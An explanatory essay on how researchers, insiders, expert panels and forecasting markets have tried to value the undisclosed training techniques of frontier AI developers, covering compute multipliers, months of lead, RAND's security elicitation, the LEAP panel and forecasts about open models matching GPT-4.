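# Expert Judgments and Forecasts of What Undisclosed Frontier AI Techniques Are Worth

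## What does it mean to put a value on undisclosed techniques?

Undisclosed frontier AI techniques are the unpublished methods, design choices and know-how that a developer uses to improve a leading AI model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their best models but keep them closed, which means that customers send requests to the company's service while the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) stay on machines the company controls. Other developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models have mostly trailed the best closed ones, and people disagree about why. One possible reason is that closed developers know things nobody else knows, and another is that they simply have more chips.

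The value of undisclosed techniques matters to anyone deciding how tightly a laboratory should guard its research, or estimating how long its lead will last. Almost nobody can measure that value. The available evidence is a scattered set of judgments: insiders' answers to questions, numbers from structured expert exercises, and forecasts of when open models would catch up. These judgments come in different units, and many of them address a related question rather than the value of the techniques.

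A developer builds a large language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. In post-training, the developer shapes the model with human feedback, worked examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Both stages use compute, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that the chips perform.

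### What developers publish and what they keep

Companies publish much more about what their models can do than about how they made them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers' openness, found that companies tend to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks but are most opaque about training data, training compute, and the use and impact of their models after release. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of that fall may come from indicators and companies added to the index in between. Stanford (2025) reported that Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 flagship and that Google was significantly late with the documents for Gemini 2.5.

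Much of what developers withhold concerns their training data: which sources they use and in what proportions, how they filter them, and what material they generate with other models or pay experts to write. In an undated newsletter essay, a researcher at Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, suggests that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data.

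Post-training methods are at least as obscure. They include the design of rewards and the practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error. The same essay reports that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out any trend. The main published figure is Anthropic's estimate of a threefold gain per year, which the company calls informal and does not explain.

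Developers also keep secret their scaling results, the records of which ideas still worked when moved from small experiments to large training runs. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many software ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A list of such failures could save a rival a lot of money, even though it contains no technique to copy. Developers also keep secret their infrastructure, the engineering that keeps thousands of chips busy at once. Outsiders see only its results, such as a model that arrived sooner or cost less.

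Measuring the value of any one technique cleanly would require two full-size training runs, one with it and one without. Only the developer could do that, and it would rarely have a reason to pay for the second run. Outsiders can try statistical methods instead, but they lack some of the data they need. To compare developers' efficiency in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) had to use a third party's estimates of the size and training data of many large closed models, and they describe those estimates as subject to substantial uncertainty. Outsiders therefore rely on judgment, and their answers depend on which quantity they are judging.

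### Four ways to state the value

One can state the value as a share of performance. Mertens and colleagues took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to this equation:

log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The period effect captures progress that all developers share. The company effect, or "secret sauce", is how much better a company's models score than their compute and date would predict. It explains 14 to 18 per cent of the differences in performance across the full set of models. At the frontier, compute is the largest factor. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of the last. A nearly 5,000-fold increase in compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7, and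 the difference between OpenAI's company effect and Meta's added only 0.3. The remainder was −1.3, because GPT-4.5 is less efficient relative to OpenAI's other models than Llama 2 70B is relative to Meta's.

The company effect includes everything that makes a company's models good for their compute, published or not, including plain competence, so those percentages don't measure the value of secrets. Microsoft and Nvidia have the largest company effects in the study, and anyone can download Minitron 4B, the efficient Nvidia model that the study singles out. A technique that a company discovered halfway through the period would count mostly toward the remainder, which accounts for a third to a half of the variation. The company effect's share also depends on which models are compared. If every laboratory had the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences and the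 company effect would explain more of them, even if the laboratories' secrets stayed the same. Finally, the sample leaves out reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the recent unpublished work has gone into these models.

A compute multiplier, which avoids the dependence on the sample, is how many times more training compute a developer would need to get the same result without the technique. With a multiplier of 2, a score that used to cost $10 million to reach costs $5 million. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the idea in a 2025 essay, where he said that every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post critical of his numbers, quotes the essay. A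 developer's effective compute is its real compute multiplied by its accumulated multipliers.

Dividing a company's effect in the regression by β, then raising 10 to that power, converts the effect into this unit. The estimates are 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers for DeepSeek and 60.5 times for Microsoft. The published coefficients imply about 10 times for OpenAI, but the standard error is so large that the data are also consistent with no advantage.

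A technique's multiplier can change with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI's summary, the Transformer was 6.3 times more efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, so it has no single multiplier. Some advances are hard to express as a multiplier at any size. Training a model to follow instructions, reason at length or handle images gives it abilities that more compute under the old method might never have produced, in which case the multiplier is infinite or meaningless.

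Months of lead are the most familiar unit for valuing undisclosed techniques. If a closed model reaches a score in January and an open-weight model reaches it in May, the lag is four months. Anyone can check this from public scores, which is why most forecasts use it. But besides the effect of secret methods, the lag reflects every other cause of delay, such as a shortage of compute, and anything that speeds up a follower, such as distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The lag is also measured between release dates, so it misses any time a company spent using a finished model internally before selling it.

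The last option is to ask what an informed person would trade for the information. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris compares a job at a frontier AI company, with an employee's normal access to private information, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would otherwise know *n* months from now. He asks how large *n* must be for him to be indifferent between the two, and his median guess is 2.5 months.

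This is the only one of the four that directly measures the value of the information, and it requires the person to commit to a number. But it covers a very broad range of information. An employee learns about unreleased models, plans and internal usage as well as training methods, and the crystal ball shows public news of every kind. The answer also depends on what the person wants the information for. A safety researcher and a rival developer could agree on every fact about a laboratory's methods and still name very different values of *n*.

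### From months of lead to a multiplier

Months and multipliers are convertible if one knows how fast methods improve. Let *a* be the yearly efficiency gain, so that the compute needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of *a* each year. Over *L* months it falls by a factor of

m = a^(L/12)

and a developer whose methods are *L* months old therefore needs *m* times as much compute as one with current methods. For a lag of four months the exponent is one third. With *a* = 3 the multiplier is about 1.4, and with *a* = 6 it is about 1.8.

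For comparison, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer can increase its training compute by a factor of 1.4 in under three months and 1.8 in about four and a half months by buying chips. On these numbers, a four-month lead in methods is real but not very large.

The result depends on *a*, which is very uncertain. The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pre-training compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. That is a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded up to 3. The 90 per cent interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a factor of between 64 and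 about 1.5 a year. The preprint gave a 95 per cent interval of only 5 to 14 months.

The figure of 6 comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score per model. They then used three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much extra compute improves capability when methods stay fixed. They attributed any remaining improvement to better methods. The result depends heavily on which family is used, with a factor of about 4 a year for Llama 2 and about 20 for Llama 3.1. They give a full range of 1 to 50, leave out distilled models, and assume the rate is the same at every scale.

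The Epoch AI essay offers a personal best guess of 10 times a year when post-training is included, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50, and warns that the guess might change from day to day. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5 times. The estimate he relies on most concerns the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it, so his figure is not quite the *a* in the formula. He notes that existing estimates disagree by an order of magnitude.

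| Estimate | What improves | Yearly gain *a* (range) | Multiplier for a four-month lag (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3 (1.5–64) | 1.4 (1.1–4.0) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Mostly pre-training | 6 (1–50) | 1.8 (1.0–3.7) |
| Epoch AI, personal guess | All training | 10 (2–50) | 2.2 (1.3–3.7) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly running the model | 2.5 (1.5–7.5) | 1.4 (1.2–2.0) |

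The last column is calculated from the one before it. Taking a cube root reduces the uncertainty somewhat, so a range of 1 to 50 in *a* becomes 1 to 3.7 in *m*. The reduction is smaller for longer lags, and at twelve months the exponent is 1, so *m* has the same range as *a*.

Some people think even the low estimates are too high for this purpose. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains (on a log scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, and most of the rest to a correction in how developers balance model size against training data, both of which were published. The blog post that quotes Amodei estimates that core learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer itself, have improved less than 10 times since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, four months of progress is worth a factor of only 1.09.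 Amodei's own guess was about 4 times a year, which the post attributes largely to double counting. When a company buys more chips, loses efficiency and then engineers it back, the recovery can be counted as a new gain. The blogger admits to having no experience of training language models, and the 30 per cent leaves out better data and new kinds of training, so it is best read as a floor for one kind of progress. A historical rate based largely on published advances is also an unreliable guide to the value of unpublished ones.

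A more awkward problem with the figure of 3 is that it comes from a statistical model that treats all laboratories as having equally good methods at any given date. People would therefore be using a rate from a model in which no laboratory has secret techniques to value those techniques. The Epoch AI essay, whose author worked on the 2024 paper, concedes that the assumption is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that because of this error, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

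The conversion itself rests on one further assumption, that the follower is exactly *L* months behind in methods. A lag in scores does not establish this. Suppose the follower matches the leader's old score *L* months later with a different amount of compute. If effective compute determines the score, then the leader's current advantage in methods is

m = a^(L/12) × (follower's compute ÷ leader's compute)

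With equal compute and *a* = 3, a four-month lag gives the leader an advantage of 1.4, as before. If the follower had only half the leader's compute, the figure is 0.7, which means the follower's methods are better and it was late only because it had less compute. If it had twice the leader's compute, the figure is 2.9. The same four-month lag can therefore occur whether the leader has a large undisclosed advantage or none. Being exactly *L* months behind also means that the follower has rediscovered everything older than that, but a data mixture that never leaked could stay valuable for years.

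### Forecasts, and how to score them

Most public numbers about open models catching up come from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Manifold, where many people put probabilities on a question that someone later settles using rules called resolution criteria. The forecast applies only to what those criteria describe. For example, a hypothetical question might ask whether an open-weight model will score at least 80 per cent on a certain science test by 31 December. The criteria would have to specify whose run of the test counts, whether a model with a restrictive licence is "open", and what happens if the test's maintainers correct it in November.

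Suppose three people answer 90, 60 and 30 per cent. The platform combines their answers into a community prediction, which is 60 per cent if it uses the median. Suppose a model then passes the mark in October. Each forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The three people score 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, and lower is better. If no model had passed, they would have scored 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. An answer of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

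Squaring the error makes honesty the best strategy. Someone who believes the probability is *p* but states *q* can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. The second term remains even when the forecaster is honest. Calibration is a different property, measured over many forecasts. Among all the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 70 per cent, about 70 per cent happen. A single question cannot show whether anyone is calibrated, and the person who said 30 per cent above may have had a sensible view and been unlucky.

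None of these tools applies directly to the value of secret techniques, because a question about that value never resolves. Whether an open model catches up by a given date does resolve, but the secrets are only one of the causes. Suppose one forecaster thinks the leader's unpublished methods are worth a factor of 5, but gives an open model an 80 per cent chance of catching up on time because she expects a rich competitor to make up the difference with more chips and release the weights. Another thinks the secrets are worth a factor of 1.2, but puts the chance at 30 per cent because he doubts that any company with enough compute will give its model away. If the open model arrives on time, her Brier score is 0.04 and his is 0.49. Lower is better, so she scores better even though he may have been right about the secrets.

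## What have researchers, insiders and expert panels said when asked?

People who work at the leading AI companies know the undisclosed techniques but mostly cannot talk about them, so outside researchers, who can talk freely, have to infer what the companies are hiding before they can judge what it is worth. The organisers of workshops and surveys on related subjects have also tended to ask experts about other things, such as how to protect the techniques or how fast AI will improve.

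### A price for inside information

In his 2026 crystal-ball comparison, Buck Shlegeris valued a job at a frontier AI company at 2.5 months of advance knowledge. He works outside those companies, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, but talks to a lot of insiders. His estimate counts only information that would help him make AI go well. It leaves out a training method that no rival will match for a year if knowing about it wouldn't help him understand how models might misbehave.

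His starting point is also unusual because he hears industry rumours and talks regularly to researchers at frontier companies. Some of them have told him things that looked to him like leaks of important proprietary information. The 2.5 months covers only what a job would add to this knowledge. Someone without his contacts would probably give a larger number, and he expects many of his readers' answers to differ from his.

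The comparison involves a job at only one company, so the estimate doesn't cover everything the industry keeps secret. Apart from gossip, an employee learns about other companies when everyone else does, and companies restrict what their own staff can see. Shlegeris thinks a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive.

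The crystal ball shows what is about to become known about every company, while the job also reveals things that may never become known, such as the exact mixture of data in a training run. Shlegeris's estimate means that he would value the two bundles of information equally, not that secrets come out after 2.5 months. For the same reason, there's little point in putting 2.5 months into the formula that turns months of lead into a compute multiplier. If methods improve threefold a year, the formula gives about 1.3, but his months measure news of every kind, and training methods are the part he cares about least.

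Shlegeris adds that his answer is similar to the median view of the AI company staff he has asked. This is the nearest thing to a survey of insiders on the question, though a very informal one. He doesn't say how many people he asked, where they work or how far apart their answers were. The spread matters because answers of 1, 2, 2.5, 9 and 24 months have the same median as five answers of 2.5 months, but support very different conclusions. Staff who are happy to discuss the question with a safety researcher may also differ from those who aren't. Shlegeris says he is not very sure of his own number and would like someone to run a proper survey.

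He also warns that if AI progress speeds up, two months of news will contain more than it does now. He expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, because competition pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. It could then grow a great deal if one company pulled far ahead by using its own AI systems for research, since that company would face less pressure to release anything.

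### Why Shlegeris ranks algorithms last

Shlegeris reaches his total by considering what employees know about safety work, new models' abilities, and algorithms and architecture. He thinks the knowledge of safety work matters most. Very little is public, for example, about how frontier companies do character training, which shapes a model's personality and values. Some employees he knows have moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI after learning how their company trains its models, but others told him that the private information did not change their views much.

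Early knowledge of what new models can do comes next. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris thinks such long delays have become rare. Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos, a model it had no plans to release at the time, one month after it began using the model internally.

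According to Shlegeris, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 was much better than most people seem to have expected, including employees of American AI companies. Those employees knew their own company's methods but still misjudged what a competitor could do without access to those methods. They may have overrated their secrets or known too little about DeepSeek's staff and chips. Either way, knowing a secret is not enough to judge its value, because the value depends on how well others can manage without it.

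He puts algorithms and architecture last for two reasons. First, he doubts the companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones despite having less compute and worse data. (Epoch AI measures the average lag since January 2026 at four months.) Second, even a big algorithmic secret might have nothing to do with safety. He believes that no publicly known change to model architecture since OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) is important for understanding alignment. The second reason would not matter to a rival developer, so only the first bears on what the techniques are worth for performance.

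That argument uses the same reasoning as the formula that adjusts a lag for differences in compute, and it relies only on public facts. It is a well-informed outsider's inference from the lag between open and closed models, so it can't independently confirm that the lag reflects a small gap in techniques.

Shlegeris notes in a footnote that developers of open-weight models probably relied heavily on distillation, so the gap in capability makes their algorithms look closer to the frontier than they are. A developer that trains on a leader's outputs gets some of the benefit of the leader's methods without learning them. The followers also have less compute, which makes their algorithms look further behind than they are. Shlegeris doesn't estimate the size of either effect, so his view that there isn't much secret sauce depends on a guess about how they balance.

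Shlegeris doesn't think it matters much that developers of open-weight models keep their data mixtures secret. But he also lists worse data as one of the handicaps these developers have had to overcome, which implies that data matters a good deal for performance. Choosing, filtering and generating training data are techniques too, so if these developers have worse data because they don't know how to improve it, his estimate leaves out part of the value of undisclosed techniques. Someone who agrees with the Epoch AI essayist that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress should therefore put that value higher than he does.

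Shlegeris names three algorithmic secrets that would have been useful to him:

- People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of data it trains on, before DeepMind published them.
- OpenAI's staff probably knew well before others that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not produce massive gains.
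- OpenAI was initially secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason in words before answering.

All three secrets are now mostly public, and Shlegeris suspects that fewer of this importance exist today. In the Chinchilla case, two companies were hiding the same result, so it gave neither an advantage over the other. The lesson about multi-step tasks is a negative result, like the lists of ideas that fail at large scale. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about reasoning. If that is true, OpenAI didn't realize that one of the most valuable techniques of the decade was a secret.

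### How long a technique stays valuable

Security specialists have considered the same techniques because companies have to decide how much inconvenience to accept to protect them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes what different levels of protection would require.

They define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system, and divide them by the stage at which developers apply them. Some, including model designs, scaling laws and ways of cleaning data, improve the main training run. Others are post-training methods, which can add a lot of capability at low cost. The rest make a finished model cheaper to run or get better answers out of it. The definition excludes chips, raw datasets and the models themselves.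 It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

This is close to what people usually mean by a laboratory's secrets, but the team had to illustrate it with techniques that have since become public, such as the Transformer. In one hypothetical example, someone obtains the core techniques for reinforcement learning from human feedback before researchers describe them publicly. That person could use them to improve every language model they train afterwards, which could be worth more than a copy of any single model. The same techniques would do little for someone without the compute, data and engineers to use them. A technique's value therefore depends partly on who receives it, so an expert who gives one number for it must have some recipient in mind.

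The study's most useful idea for valuing techniques is shelf life, how long an insight gives its owner an advantage. An insight can lose its value because a better method replaces it or someone else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks, while others might give one for years.

A technique's value depends on how long it stays exclusive as well as on its compute multiplier. Suppose a company spends $100 million a month on training and has a technique with a multiplier of 1.5. Without the technique, it would have to spend $150 million a month for the same results, so the technique saves $50 million a month for as long as it stays exclusive. The total saving is $100 million if a rival finds the technique after two months, and $1.2 billion if nobody finds or replaces it for two years. Two experts who agree on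 the multiplier could therefore disagree by a factor of twelve about what the technique is worth.

Shelf life is also harder to judge than the multiplier. An employee can measure a multiplier by running experiments, but to estimate how long it will last, she needs to know what rival laboratories are working on. The story about OpenAI and reasoning models suggests that even a leading company can misjudge it.

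The RAND team did not estimate a shelf life or a multiplier for any particular insight, and they say they do not try to quantify the effects of losing one. They leave it to each company to decide which insights are sensitive. When they describe the importance of algorithmic progress in general, they cite the threefold yearly gain from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, not an estimate from their own experts.

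### What the RAND experts rated

The study's expert elicitation had 20 participants. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and ten contributed remotely. Two weeks before the workshop, the organisers sent out definitions and worksheets, on which participants rated how feasible various threats were and how well security measures would work. Workshop participants discussed what counts as an algorithmic insight, who could obtain one, and which protections make a real difference. The team also held 45-minute interviews with eight experts.

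The participants could judge how hard a technique would be to protect, but as a group they had no special knowledge of how much it would improve a model. Eight of the 20 worked in security engineering or security leadership, and most of the others specialised in particular kinds of threat. Only one was listed under AI research and one under AI safety.

The ratings would also be a poor format for judging value. According to the methods chapter, experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the team combined and converted to a five-point scale. (A later chapter describes the ratings as running from 1 to 5, without mentioning the conversion.) The resulting score measures how many experts agree, not how large they think the effect is. If 12 of 20 experts say yes and the conversion is linear, the score is 3.4. A score of 5 means that everyone said yes, even if they all had a modest effect in mind.

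The team recorded some of the experts' views on what makes an insight valuable. It sorted the discussions under headings that include the size of an improvement, the effort needed to discover or validate it, the importance of knowing what does not work, and how easily people can pass on an idea, for example by explaining it in a 30-minute call. The team attached no numbers to these headings.

The experts largely agreed on basic security but disagreed about measures that would seriously slow down research. Most experts on both sides accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be very disruptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether a company's insights are valuable enough to justify the disruption. The main disagreement was therefore about the value of those insights, which nobody had asked the experts to estimate.

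### Ten kilobytes a month

The RAND team cite Romeo Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) as an example of a more quantitative approach. Dean wrote it in April 2025 as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. To measure how well a company protects its algorithmic secrets, he imagines ranking everything the company learned in the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of plain text, which is roughly 1,700 words of English. He counts a company as secure against a given kind of adversary if it has a 95 per cent chance of losing no more than one of those ten kilobytes.

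The unit reflects the fact that a month's most important discoveries may fit on a few pages. But it measures the amount of information, not its value. Usefulness serves only to rank the information, so losing the most useful kilobyte counts the same as losing the tenth most useful, even if the first contains a breakthrough and the tenth a minor adjustment. The unit also covers only one month. A competitor starting from behind would need the results of many earlier months as well, and Dean doesn't estimate what that accumulated knowledge is worth.

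Some of his numbers are rough. He says the secrets are about a million times smaller than a frontier model's weights, but the sizes he gives, 1 kilobyte and 2 terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion.

Dean based some of his forecasts partly on anonymous polls at two AI security events. In November 2024, 27 of the 30 people at a workshop in Berkeley said whether they agreed with three statements about the security of AI companies. In January 2025, ten people in an online session gave numerical estimates, including probabilities. Dean published the raw results, so readers can see how he used them. For example, the ten participants gave a 41.5 per cent chance that a very large data centre project would meet the highest security standard before 2028. Dean adjusted this upwards because his scenario assumes faster progress, and he predicted that the leading American company would reach that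 standard around the end of 2027.

None of the poll questions he published covers what the secrets are worth. The closest is about how much better American AI systems would have to be at hacking for the United States to gain an extra month of lead through sabotage.

The forecast assumes that China stays about six months behind the best internal American models until early 2027. This assumption comes from the wider scenario, not the polls, and is the closest the forecast comes to a value for undisclosed techniques. If both sides had equal compute and the whole lag came from better methods, the American advantage would be a multiplier of about 1.7 with methods improving threefold a year, or 3.2 with methods improving tenfold. Any shortage of chips in China would lower those figures. Dean's six months also differs from the lag that Epoch AI measures, because it compares China with models that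 American companies have not yet released. A comparison of released models alone would show a shorter lag, unless Chinese companies also held back their models for a similar time.

Dean also expects Chinese developers to keep sharing their algorithms until they get close to the frontier. He argues that while they are behind, they are unlikely to discover anything that would help the American leaders, and they probably gain more by learning from each other. On this view, secrecy is mainly valuable to the leaders, so a follower's willingness to publish is weak evidence of how much its techniques would be worth to someone else.

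### One question in a large expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger, and its organisers can later check its forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute began the panel's monthly surveys in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff from frontier AI companies. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose predictions in past tournaments were unusually accurate.

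For many questions, panelists give a range as well as a best guess. A panelist's 25th percentile forecast is the value she thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. These answers let Murphy and colleagues separate each person's own uncertainty from the disagreement between people. Across the questions that allowed for uncertainty, 49 per cent of the variation came from individual uncertainty and 51 per cent from disagreement. Shlegeris reports only a median for company staff, which doesn't show how uncertain each person was or how much they disagreed.

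One of the 18 questions in the first three surveys, "Open vs Proprietary Polarity", compared open and closed models. Panelists forecast the mean benchmark performance of the best closed-weight models and of the best open-weight models. The benchmarks were FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software engineering, and ARC-AGI-2, which tests abstract reasoning. The other 17 questions covered subjects such as electricity use, drug discovery, employment and AI companions, and none of them dealt with secret methods.

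A forecast of two scores gives a gap in percentage points, which is hard to convert into months or a multiplier because benchmark scores typically rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100 per cent. Suppose the log-odds of a correct answer rise by 2 a year for both open and closed models, and open models are always exactly four months behind. The best open model then scores about 2.6 per cent when the best closed model scores 5, 34 when it scores 50, and 91 when it scores 95. The gap grows from 2.4 points to 16 and then shrinks to 4, although the lag never changes. A panelist who forecasts a narrowing gap may therefore only be expecting the benchmark to become too easy.

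Separate forecasts of the two scores also don't show what a panelist believes about the gap between them. She might have no idea whether the best closed model will score 50 or 90 per cent, but feel confident that the best open model will score ten points lower in either case. Her two ranges would both be wide, and anyone who subtracted one from the other would wrongly conclude that she was unsure about the gap.

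The answers to the LEAP question show how far behind experts expect open models to be, but not how much of that gap they would attribute to secret techniques. Even a precise forecast of the gap would not compare secret methods with published ones, because the developer of an open-weight model may have used many undisclosed techniques of its own.

Some later surveys covered subjects that would have suited a question about undisclosed techniques. The fourth, in November and December 2025, was about AI research and development. The institute's highlights, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, cover a difficult coding benchmark, the hiring of junior staff, AI companies' value per employee and data centre construction. The highlights of the eighth survey, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), cover when human-level AI will arrive,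 the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, and AI's effects on society. Neither set of highlights compares open and closed models. The ninth survey, introduced in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes, cybercrime and when a major government will restrict the release of a model. Such a restriction could affect whether an open model catches up, regardless of what its developer knows.

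The panel's other results offer some indirect evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that industry experts gave much the same forecasts as computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. The differences were small and rarely statistically significant. If the leading companies had undisclosed techniques that promised much faster progress than outsiders expect, people who knew about them should forecast faster progress.

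This is only weak evidence that no such techniques exist. Many people in industry have never seen a frontier laboratory's methods, and a technical lead of a few months would hardly affect a forecast for 2030. The agreement between groups also doesn't show that they are right. The panel's experts have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks, and the institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project, because of a flaw in how it framed one question.

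The leaders of frontier AI companies predicted much faster progress than the median panelist, with human-level or superhuman AI arriving between 2026 and 2029. Their optimism could partly reflect what they know about undisclosed techniques, since they are among the few people who know everything their company is keeping secret. But they also have investors to persuade, and their timelines can't be used to separate the effect of secret techniques from that of the enormous amounts of compute they plan to buy.

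## Did forecasters foresee an open model as good as GPT-4?

Unlike most of the judgments described so far, forecasts about matching GPT-4 can be checked, because the deadlines have passed and the platforms have settled several of the questions. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. According to *GPT4All* (2023), a paper about some of the early open alternatives, OpenAI's technical report contained virtually no details of the model's architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. Anyone who wanted to match GPT-4 had to work out how from other sources.

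But an open model as good as GPT-4 needed more than good methods. *Open-source Language Models* (Huang, 2023), a report based on interviews and case studies, separates the inputs that determine what kind of project a developer can take on from the know-how that turns those inputs into a model, and treats incentives as a further factor. Of these, only the know-how relates to undisclosed techniques.

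### "No moat" and "totally hopeless"

In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, circulated a document inside the company. It leaked, and the consulting firm SemiAnalysis published it on 4 May in Patel and Ahmad (2023), *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Daniel (2023), *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory*, named Sernau as the author. A moat, in Buffett's sense, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. Sernau wrote that Google had no moat and that "we have no secret sauce". He predicted that open-source models would eventually eclipse OpenAI's unless OpenAI changed its stance, but he didn't say when.

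Sernau had two reasons for thinking secrecy was worth little. Google's researchers regularly left for other companies, so he assumed those companies knew everything Google knew. Research institutions worldwide were also exploring the same ideas, which would reduce the value of whatever Google kept secret. His is one of the few public judgments by an insider directly about undisclosed techniques. But the first reason only shows that the big companies had few secrets from each other. Their shared knowledge helps open developers only if one of those companies releases its models.

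Sernau's evidence came from what people had done with LLaMA, a language model from Meta whose weights leaked in early March. Within weeks, volunteers and university groups had trained it to follow instructions and hold conversations. They mostly used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which cheaply trains a small set of changes to a model instead of all its weights. Vicuna's developers said their 13-billion-parameter version, which cost $300 to train, matched Google's chatbot Bard. In a test of another version, Koala, users preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Sernau complained that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

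That comparison overstates what the outsiders achieved, because the $100 covered only the last step, after Meta had paid for the pre-training. None of the tests in Sernau's timeline compared an open model with GPT-4, and he admitted that the method behind Vicuna's claim, in which GPT-4 graded the answers, was suspect. Vicuna's developers had also trained it on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. This is distillation, which requires a stronger model to copy from, so Vicuna's performance is poor evidence that the stronger model's developer has no secrets worth keeping.

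When Patel and Ahmad published the memo, they said that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later said in an interview that he thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seemed to take the opposite view in June 2023. Zee News reported that at an event in India, Rajan Anandan, a former Google vice president, asked him where an Indian team should start to build a substantial foundation model (a large general-purpose model that developers can adapt to many uses). In DailyAI's fuller version of the reply, Altman said that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", that it was Anandan's job to try anyway, and that he believed both.

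News reports treated this remark as a claim about talent, or about India. Storyboard18 reported that Altman, visiting India in February 2025, said it was about cost and had perhaps been taken out of context. He still thought staying at the frontier of pre-trained models was expensive. He had an obvious interest in both the remark and the explanation, since OpenAI benefits when potential rivals give up and, by 2025, cheap Chinese models had made the remark look foolish. But his explanation fits the question he was asked, which was about start-ups.

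On that reading, Altman and Sernau hardly disagree. A small team could not afford to pre-train a model like GPT-4 but could do a lot with a model that somebody else had pre-trained. Neither said whether a company as rich as Meta would match GPT-4 and release the weights, which the forecasting questions came to depend on.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was bolder than either. On 14 October 2023 he wrote that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". A Manifold market on his prediction, *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?*, would resolve Yes if Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, judged that open models were decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones at the end of 2025. Traders at one stage put the chance at 12 per cent. Matching GPT-4, a model from March 2023, is much easier than beating every closed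 model on the market, so someone could reasonably bet against LeCun and still expect an open model as good as GPT-4.

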